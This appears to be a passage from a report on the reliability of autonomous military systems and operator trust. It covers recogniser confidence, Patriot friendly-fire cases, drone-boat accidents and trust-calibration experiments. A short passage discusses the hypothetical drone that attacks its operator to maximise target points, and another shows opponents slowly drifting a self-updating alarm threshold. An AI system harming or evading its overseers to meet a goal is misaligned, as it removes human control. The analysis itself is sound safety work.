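Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that AI systems fail differently from mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. An image-recognition system trained mostly on desert scenes may struggle in a jungle, and a prototype may succeed in a field demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical parts can also fail without warning, so the contrast is slightly overstated. But nobody can list every scene a camera might encounter, as an engineer usually can with the loads and temperatures that affect a pump.

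### Why a recogniser can be confident and wrong

An officer might hope that the software would at least signal its doubts. Many recognisers attach a percentage to each label, but the percentage means less than it appears to. The software first gives a score, s, to every label it knows. It then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100, often with a formula called softmax:

confidence in label k = exp(s_k) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all labels j)

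Suppose the boat's software can label objects only as warships, fishing boats or ferries, and the boat encounters a floating crane. The software might give "warship" a score of 4, "fishing boat" 1 and "ferry" 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6, exp(1) about 2.7 and exp(0) is 1, its confidence in "warship" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 94 per cent. This figure means only that the crane looks more like a warship than like a fishing boat or a ferry. The software has no label for "something else", so it must divide 100 per cent among three wrong labels.

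The formula can also give high confidence when visibility is poor. If fog lowered all three scores by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, the result would still be 94 per cent, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Real fog usually changes those differences too, so confidence may fall, but this is not guaranteed.

Developers can adjust the confidence percentages so that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. But they have to base the adjustment on data they already have, so it may not hold after a distribution shift. A rule that the boat should report only labels above 90 per cent would not filter out the crane. Engineers can add separate checks for unfamiliar inputs, though these also have limits.

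### Two illustrative calculations

The figures in both of these examples are invented. Suppose a recogniser is right 98 per cent of the time in clear views and 80 per cent in obscured ones. On a day when 10 per cent of its views are obscured, its error rate is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.038, or 3.8 per cent

If smoke and fog raise the obscured share to 60 per cent, the error rate becomes

0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.128, or 12.8 per cent

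Errors are now more than three times as common, only because the mixture of views has changed. Even on the better day, more than half of the errors came from the tenth of views that were obscured. The calculation may understate the increase in errors because it treats "obscured" as one condition. Accuracy would probably be much lower in thick smoke than in thin mist, and a day with more obscured views may also have more heavily obscured ones.

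The other example concerns what an alarm means. A detector raises an alarm for 95 per cent of hostile vessels and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of harmless ones. If h is the share of vessels that are hostile, then

share of alarms that are right = 0.95h / (0.95h + 0.05(1 − h))

A detector might flag 95 per cent of hostile vessels and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. If half of 2,000 vessels are hostile, it raises 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right. If one vessel in twenty is hostile, there are 100 hostile vessels and 1,900 harmless ones. The detector then raises 95 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 50 per cent are right.

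If the officer moves the boat from a battle zone to a busy shipping lane, she should believe the detector's alarms much less, even though the manufacturer's figures remain true and each alarm looks the same on her screen. Overall accuracy does not reveal this drop in the alarms' reliability, because the detector judges 95 per cent of all vessels correctly in both places.

Decoys make this worse. If the shipping lane also contains 100 decoys that fool the detector 60 per cent of the time, the detector raises 250 alarms, of which 95, or 38 per cent, are correct.

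A published false-alarm rate can therefore be hard to interpret. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports a rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that identifies drones by their sound, according to The Decoder's summary, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. If the rate means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, operators can believe nearly all of them. If it means that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, and only one sound in a hundred comes from a drone, then most alarms are false even if the network never misses a drone.

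### Why military use is harder than commercial use

Experience with commercial systems applies only partly to military ones. The Defense Science Board gave three reasons in 2016: armed forces often cannot arrange the surroundings to suit the system, people cannot always step in where it falls short, and an adversary works to defeat it. The board's report mentions mines where haul trucks drive themselves, using precise satellite positioning, obstacle detection and links to the other vehicles on the site. Unfamiliar situations are rare there because the mine's owner can survey the roads and decide who enters. The officer can do neither in the strait. If jamming also stops her from helping by radio, the software has to handle unfamiliar situations alone, and those are the ones it handles worst.

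In 2016 the board wrote that autonomous systems in service did not yet face a motivated adversary. In Ukraine they now do, and the opponents there keep adapting. Militarnyi's *Researchers: Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite navigation. If they are right, Ukrainian jammers could have worked as well as before and still have protected less. Measurements of how jamming affects a weapon can go out of date within months.

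Commercial and military use differ in degree. Self-driving cars also meet weather that companies can't control, and card companies' fraud-detection software faces people who adapt to it. But a bank that blocks a genuine payment can usually fix the mistake with a phone call. The board also observed that commercial designers rarely have to consider "high-regret outcomes" in unpredictable and contested places. That may matter as much as its three main reasons, because an error rate that is tolerable for parcel delivery can be unacceptable for weapons.

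A European test gives some idea of how far civilian training carries over to military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors only on finding people and vehicles. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which the project's partners had recorded at military and testing sites in France and Norway. Some showed snow or rain, and trees hid some of the targets. Nobody outside the project had access to the footage, so the detectors' developers could not have trained on it.

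The best detector approached an average precision of only 30 per cent. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on footage shot from the air but worsened them on footage shot from the ground. All the aerial test footage came from France and all the ground test footage from Norway, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place and weather.

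Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train such systems on military data. This conclusion suits their project, which aims to build a shared military image database and has several arms manufacturers as partners, but the low scores do support it. The four recognition studies with real or edited photographs are less independent than they look, because TNO staff worked on all of them and some share authors, images or models.

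In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about civilian technology. They assume it is relevant and ask what engineers must add, test or harden before it can be trusted in conditions civilian developers never had to anticipate. They have an interest in the answer, because they work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers to help adapt civilian technology for military use. But they distinguish between what civilian projects have already validated and what nobody has yet shown to work against an adversary.

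### Performance in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine still depend heavily on people. CSIS found no systems there that find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Steckler (2026) interviewed members of the US Defense Department, the Ukrainian forces and industry for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, and also concludes that drone autonomy is improving but requires significant involvement by pilots. The evidence on performance therefore concerns particular functions, mainly terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone on the last stretch to its target.

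The Decoder reports that, according to CSIS, such guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Manufacturers have an interest in high figures, and interviews cannot rule out that crews used the newer drones against easier targets or in better conditions.

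Even if the true gain is smaller, it arises because a pilot needs a stable radio link, which is often missing on the battlefield, while the software on board can carry on without one. More autonomy can therefore make a drone more trustworthy under jamming. But camera guidance requires a view of the target, so smoke or fog that hardly affects a radio link may now determine whether the drone hits. Conditions also affect the range of automatic target recognition, which CSIS puts at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions.

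Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the country's defence-technology accelerator, claim that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The number of strikes would rise if crews launched more of these drones, so the increase is weak evidence of reliability. Brave1 also wants the armed forces to adopt the technology as widely as possible.

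The two bodies have published more useful evidence from their first large trial of guidance modules, in September 2026. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, a Ukrainian news report, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each of seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

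Two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. If a drone's true hit rate is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. A hit rate of 70 per cent would give a 78 per cent chance of passing, and a hit rate of 90 per cent would give a 97 per cent chance. The six passes suggest that most of the modules work reasonably well in that test, but they cannot distinguish a good module from an excellent one.

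All the companies flew the same scenario, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't show how much each module's hit rate would fall in fog, behind smoke or among decoys. РБК-Украина adds that soldiers will decide whether to use the function on a particular mission. A crew facing a smoke-covered road will have to decide without a hit rate for smoke.

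## Where does unintended behaviour come from?

Unintended behaviour is any action that the people responsible for an uncrewed system did not mean it to take, even if the software followed its instructions exactly. It can happen in clear weather with every sensor working. The most serious kind is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

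*Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) divides the risks of such weapons into technical ones, such as hacking and software too large to test fully, and socio-technical ones, which arise between the weapon and people, law or society. Serious accidents tend to involve both kinds, and knowing which kind is involved doesn't tell an engineer what to repair, so sorting them by mechanism is more useful.

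### Six mechanisms

A rule that was sound when designers wrote it can be wrong in the situation where the system later applies it. If the patrol boat loses its radio link, its rule is to steer home along a stored route, which is sensible until the enemy mines that route. The Defense Science Board noted in 2012 that troops often used uncrewed systems in ways their engineers had not anticipated. The Board admired their ingenuity, but each new use also means that the system applies old rules in situations nobody has checked.

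A system can become less trustworthy the longer it runs, even if the enemy and the weather stay the same. In 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. A 1992 US General Accounting Office report, excerpted in The Register (2004), traced the failure to software in the battery's control computer. The tracking error grew as the computer kept running.

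Two subsystems can each meet their specification and still fail together. Suppose an uncrewed boat's navigation software stops sending throttle commands whenever the engine should idle, while the engine controller keeps obeying the last command until a new one arrives. Testing either part alone would reveal no fault, but if the last command was full throttle, the boat would keep going at full speed when it should stop.

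A poorly specified goal leaves out something its authors cared about. Suppose the software picks the route with the highest score, where

score = minutes with the target in view − k × near misses

Suppose a boat scores each route by the minutes it gives, minus k for each near miss. One route gives 50 minutes and no near misses. Another gives 58 minutes but crosses a ferry lane and has three near misses. If the designers forgot about ferries, k is zero and the boat takes the ferry lane, by 58 to 50. If they set k at 2, it still takes the ferry lane, by 52 to 50. It takes the other route if k is 5, by 50 to 43. The designers therefore have to think of near misses and also guess how heavily to count them.

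Machines that behave well alone may behave badly together. If two uncrewed boats meet head-on and both turn towards the same patch of open water, they are on a collision course again, and identical software may make them repeat the mistake. Machines that share data can also spread an error. If one boat reports a vessel that isn't there and three others pass the report on, an officer may believe that all four boats detected it.

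Learning after fielding changes a system that testers have already approved. Suppose the boat's software raises an alarm when a vessel comes closer than half the "normal" distance, and updates that distance after each encounter:

new normal = 0.9 × old normal + 0.1 × latest distance

If an opponent's boats always approach to 60 per cent of the distance the software treats as normal, they never set off the alarm, but each encounter lowers the normal distance by 4 per cent. After forty encounters it has fallen from 500 metres to about 98. Nobody has edited the code, and the software has updated itself as its designers intended.

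Human error at the interface often occurs when an order affects the machine differently from how the operator expects. For example, a button may do different things in different modes, and the operator may forget which mode is on. An error of this kind contributed to the second of two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot system

Patriot is crewed, with operators in a truck-mounted control station connected to a radar and missile launchers. It is still relevant here because its software can select and engage targets while people supervise, and because official inquiries examined its accidents in detail.

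*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot air defence system's two modes, drawing on the author's more than 35 years of work on Army air defence as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify.

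The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles such as the Scud arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the apparent success against Scuds then made the Army complacent.

### The Tornado, March 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested the jet's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the RAF board of inquiry's conclusion that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without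 IFF.

The Patriot battery below them was protecting ground troops from missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that software was in charge. The battery could check Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used, so the crew lacked one possible way of recognising the Tornado.

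As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to engage early and trust the system. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

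According to FlightGlobal, the crew had less than a minute, and the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army of how well Patriot's designers had allowed for human performance, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, perhaps one starting at first detection and the other at a later warning. Even a minute is little time to check an aircraft's identity through another unit's radio.

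The authorities also emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) gave the battery's misidentification as the immediate cause. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the missing codes and the routes planned for returning aircraft. The longer list is more useful because working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but the next aircraft with an IFF fault would have faced the same danger.

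### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again.

On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired at the false track once a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

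A measure meant to give people more control had changed the effect of an ordinary order. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board, unlike the officer at the time, knew how the engagement had ended.

Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, adds details in *Blue On Blue* that come partly from unnamed sources. By his account, the screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile and that it would land on the battery that fired. The crew could have opened a display of the target's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a missile, but the interceptors launched before the crew could check it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's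 screen also began to show White's flight leader as a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

These accounts disagree about the fault. Riggs says the software labelled a real aircraft as a missile, and Hawley described it that way in 2007. In Hawley's 2017 account, the missile was only a false track, and the aircraft was in the wrong place. Better classification would help with the first fault, and protection against interference would help with the second. Riggs says the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the question may never be settled. Central Command's inquiry found that the operators believed the missile was real, according to a Washington Post article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

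### Figures and known faults

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) examined Patriot's record in the war. It counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, of which it judged eight successful and the ninth probably so, while the U.S. Army (2004) claimed all nine. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force called this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though 41,000 divided by 9 is closer to 4,600. The two wrongful engagements bring the total for US batteries to 11, which gives two very different error rates:

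friendly aircraft shot down per sortie = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent

friendly aircraft as a share of engagements = 2 / 11 ≈ 18 per cent

Both figures are correct. The second is much higher because real targets were rare, as with the detector's alarms in a busy shipping lane. The second figure is also imprecise. With only 11 engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 2 to 52 per cent, treating the engagements as independent. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a fault that occurred once in a million chances would produce two accidents on average.

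Mode 4 had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The task force also criticised the weak data links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It faulted a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

Hawley found that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. According to an internal Army report that Riggs describes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

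Training had also narrowed. For 12 years officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft "have atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army's inquiry criticised training that drilled routines instead of judgement.

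Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. But the task force reached much the same view, and a 2006 Army test supports it. The Army was trying out revised software and a new command arrangement meant to prevent such accidents, but simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley thought inadequate training was again part of the reason.

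### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California during a US Navy test. The support boat overturned, according to a statement quoted by DefenseScoop. In a Reuters investigation published by TRT World, four people said the uncrewed vessel, built by BlackSea Technologies, had suddenly accelerated and thrown the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, the vessel had reportedly received an inadvertent command.

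A few weeks later, in a separate test off California, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes video obtained by Reuters, which shows a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up over the grey boat.

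Reuters, citing one unnamed person, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If that is right, the most likely mechanism is a mismatch between subsystems. For example, a towed boat that still accepts throttle commands is dangerous if one subsystem has it listed as parked and another as ready to sail. The source did not say publicly how much each cause contributed. It is also unclear whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and did not turn.

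The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents, and none of these reports cites an official finding. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish that the software was at fault. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

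### The drone that did not attack its operator

In 2023 the US Air Force denied running a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator, a story that had spread widely after a colonel's reported remarks. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the colonel had described "a hypothetical thought experiment", as Losey and Demarest (2023) reported on 2 June in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

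The story still illustrates a poorly specified goal. If software scores points only for destroying targets, it loses none for harming whatever stands in its way, including a person who can call off the attack. The argument is sound and designers should take it seriously, but nobody ran the simulation, so the story is not evidence that any military drone has behaved like this or of how likely one would be to do so.

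### How strong the evidence is

It is usually much easier to establish that an accident happened than why.

| Event | Evidence that it happened | Evidence for its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed Scud, 1991 | Strong | Strong: official audit |
| Tornado, 2003 | Strong | Strong: published inquiry with flight data and witnesses from both countries |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Strong | Moderate: official inquiries, but conflicting accounts and no battalion recordings |
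| Towed drone boat, 2025 | Strong: quoted statement and several sources | Weak: one unnamed source |
| Drone-boat collision, 2025 | Strong: video | Weak: one unnamed source |
| Drone attacking its operator, 2023 | None: the Air Force denied it | None |

The recent accidents are the least well explained, partly because militaries take so long to publish their findings. Central Command released its report on the F/A-18 more than 20 months after the event. At that pace, findings on the 2025 boat accidents would appear in early 2027, and findings on any 2026 accidents would appear later still.

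### Are these just ordinary faults?

A sceptic could argue that nothing in these cases is specific to autonomy. A power supply failed, nobody loaded a set of codes, an officer forgot a setting, and a boat received the wrong command, and each of these faults has an ordinary fix. Patriot followed fixed rules, so by the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition it was automated, not autonomous.

People make similar mistakes without such software. In a third incident of the 2003 war, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, groups the Patriot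 accidents with three cases in which crewed air defences shot down airliners: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752.

We can test the objection by asking whether the same fault would have caused the same harm if a person had needed to approve the action. In the Tornado case, the missile crew did approve the launch, so requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft unless the crew also had better information or more time. In the F/A-18 case, the order to bring the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile if the system had been in semi-automatic mode. The officer's mistake was an ordinary one, but it led straight to a launch because people had delegated the decision to fire to the system.

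The 2025 accidents are harder to judge. A boat under simple remote control can also receive a mistaken command, so autonomy may have had little to do with the capsizing. Autonomy's role in the collision depends on what the moving boat's software detected and was allowed to do, and that information is not public.

The sceptic is therefore right about where most of these faults began, but autonomy still matters because delegation determines how far an ordinary fault can go before someone has a chance to stop it. Training is part of the same problem, because what crews need to learn depends on what the software does. After 1991 the Army relied more on Patriot's automatic mode while cutting its operators' training and using less experienced crews. Hawley argues that an automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew lacks the training to supervise it.

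Taking decisions back from the software also creates risks. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

Two of the six mechanisms, poorly specified goals and learning after fielding, are not known to have contributed to any of these accidents. This is only weakly reassuring, because Patriot's rules were fixed. Systems that choose their own routes or keep learning in the field would be exposed to both mechanisms.

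## Do operators notice when a system no longer deserves their trust?

Operators can often prevent harm if they notice a fault in time, but the people supervising the two Patriot launches of 2003 did not notice in time. Experiments on trust suggest this is common. People react strongly to failures they can see, but are much worse at noticing a slow decline or a wrong answer that looks like earlier correct ones.

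### Calibrated trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is an action, and it does not always match the person's trust. An officer may trust the patrol boat's autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because she has no alternative.

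Besides calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, Lee and See describe resolution and specificity, which matter when conditions change. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in ability. If the boat's success rate falls from 99 to 70 per cent and the officer's confidence in it hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she trusts the steering and the target recognition separately. With high temporal specificity, her trust rises and falls with the boat's ability during the mission, whereas trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes, even if it is right on average.

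The psychologists Hoff and Bashir divide trust by its source, and Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, apply the same division to military AI. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how difficult the task is and how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from experience with a system and from its reputation. Based on this framework, Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected that people might trust similar automation differently in military and consumer settings, which is a reason to be careful when applying results from one to the other.

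People who are disposed to trust automation may not be worse at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which an automated system's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of the system's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Recruiting only sceptics might therefore give a navy worse supervisors, though even the high scorers missed almost half the failures.

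### Why an average misleads

An officer rarely has a separate record of how the boat performs in each condition. She has her own experience, which mixes good conditions with bad, and perhaps an overall figure from the manufacturer. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), attribute some misplaced trust in aviation to pilots knowing only an aid's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide, case by case, whether to follow it.

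Suppose, with invented figures, that the boat's software identifies vessels correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 70 per cent in clutter, and that 20 per cent of its judgements are in clutter. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, or 90 per cent

The officer is right 85 per cent of the time in both conditions. If she compares that with the software's 90 per cent, she will always accept its answer. In clutter she will then be right 70 per cent of the time instead of 85, a loss of 15 points. If she used her own judgement in clutter and the software's elsewhere, the overall accuracy would be

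0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93, or 93 per cent

Constant reliance lowers overall performance by only three points, which would be easy to miss in a report on the whole mission. But all the extra errors occur in clutter.

To gain those three points, she has to recognise when the boat is in clutter. If she takes over in a share q of cluttered cases and, by mistake, in a share f of clear ones, then

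change in accuracy = 0.03q − 0.08f

If she takes over in half the cluttered cases and a fifth of the clear ones, the result is −0.001, so she does very slightly worse than if she never took over. General suspicion of the software doesn't help her unless she can direct it at the right moments.

The operator is slow to adjust her trust through experience. Suppose she judges the software by its last 100 answers, all given in clear conditions, and the boat then enters clutter. On average, the software's record falls to 85 per cent, her own accuracy, only after 40 answers in clutter. If the boat leaves after 100 answers in clutter, the record takes another 60 answers to return to 85 per cent, so she distrusts the software long after it has become reliable again. This also assumes that she soon learns which answers were right, which is unlikely on a real patrol.

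### Do people follow a change in reliability?

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested people with an aid whose accuracy changed as they worked. Participants recruited online judged whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, which were in a ratio of 51 to 49. They then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the 80 people analysed and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

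Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. Their behaviour changed a little. When they disagreed with the aid, participants whose aid was improving became more likely to switch to its answer, and those whose aid was getting worse became less likely to. Among the latter, switching fell by about 3 percentage points per block of 50 trials, or roughly 15 points in all, while the aid's accuracy fell by 50 points. Neither group's trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

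Participants may have made even this small adjustment without noticing the change. Someone who disagrees with a very accurate aid is usually wrong and may already be unsure, so she might switch to its answer more often without having formed any opinion of the aid. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. Operators in the field often lack it too, but unlike people paid a few dollars to sort colours, they have training and a stake in the result.

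The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people tend to trust automation too much and too quickly, and that they are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. They may therefore miss a slow decline in reliability because each change is small. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening.

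### Trust after a visible failure

A failure that people can see has a much stronger effect on trust. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) varied how well a robot guided people through a navigation task, then measured their trust in a second round. Trust fell significantly after a single failure.

This can look like an overreaction, but the figures above suggest that it may be reasonable. If the officer cannot see whether the boat is in clutter, she starts with a 20 per cent chance that it is. An error is six times as likely in clutter as in clear conditions, so one known error raises that chance to

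(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.60, or 60 per cent

If conditions stay the same, the software's next answer now has an 80 per cent chance of being right, compared with 85 per cent for her own. She should take over until she knows more. She would be wrong to keep distrusting the boat after it had clearly left the clutter.

An early failure can damage learned trust more than a later one, because one error in the first ten answers leaves a record of 90 per cent, while one in a hundred leaves 99 per cent. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a robot's autonomous functions unreliable at different points in a series of difficult runs. The drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy. But people's trust was more strongly related to their own actions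 than to the robot's performance. An operator who handles a period of unreliability well may therefore trust the system more than its performance justifies.

Designers have also looked for ways to restore trust after a failure. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) found in *When Should a Robot Apologize* that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one. This is useful if the failure was a rare accident. But if the boat failed because the harbour was crowded, a well-timed apology could persuade the officer to trust it again while the harbour is still crowded.

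### Showing the system's confidence

If an average misleads people, a display might instead show the system's current confidence. McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing.

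*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the display led many of those pilots to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment found no overall benefit from showing users how confident an automated aid was in its advice. In a simulation, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right. These labels were accurate. The students who saw them used them, but their gains on some missions were offset by losses on others. They rejected wrong advice 74 per cent of the time when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent when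 it was highly confident.

The pilots may have done better because they were experts, because their display changed continuously, or because a bad decision could stall the aircraft. The two experiments don't show which. In both, the confidence measure shown to people was informative, but a recogniser in unfamiliar conditions can assign 94 per cent confidence to a wrong label. The students' results suggest that people would be especially likely to accept such a label.

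Some systems show such information only when it seems necessary. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes earlier work in which cues that appeared when a person trusted a machine too much or too little improved the team's performance. This gives the operator less to read, but the machine must first reliably estimate whether it or the person will do better.

### Advice, explanation and wrong answers

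Faulty advice can be worse than none. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Accurate information helped both aided groups, but with inaccurate information they performed worse than the pilots without an aid. The harm was especially large for the pilots whose display told them what to do. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking the evidence.

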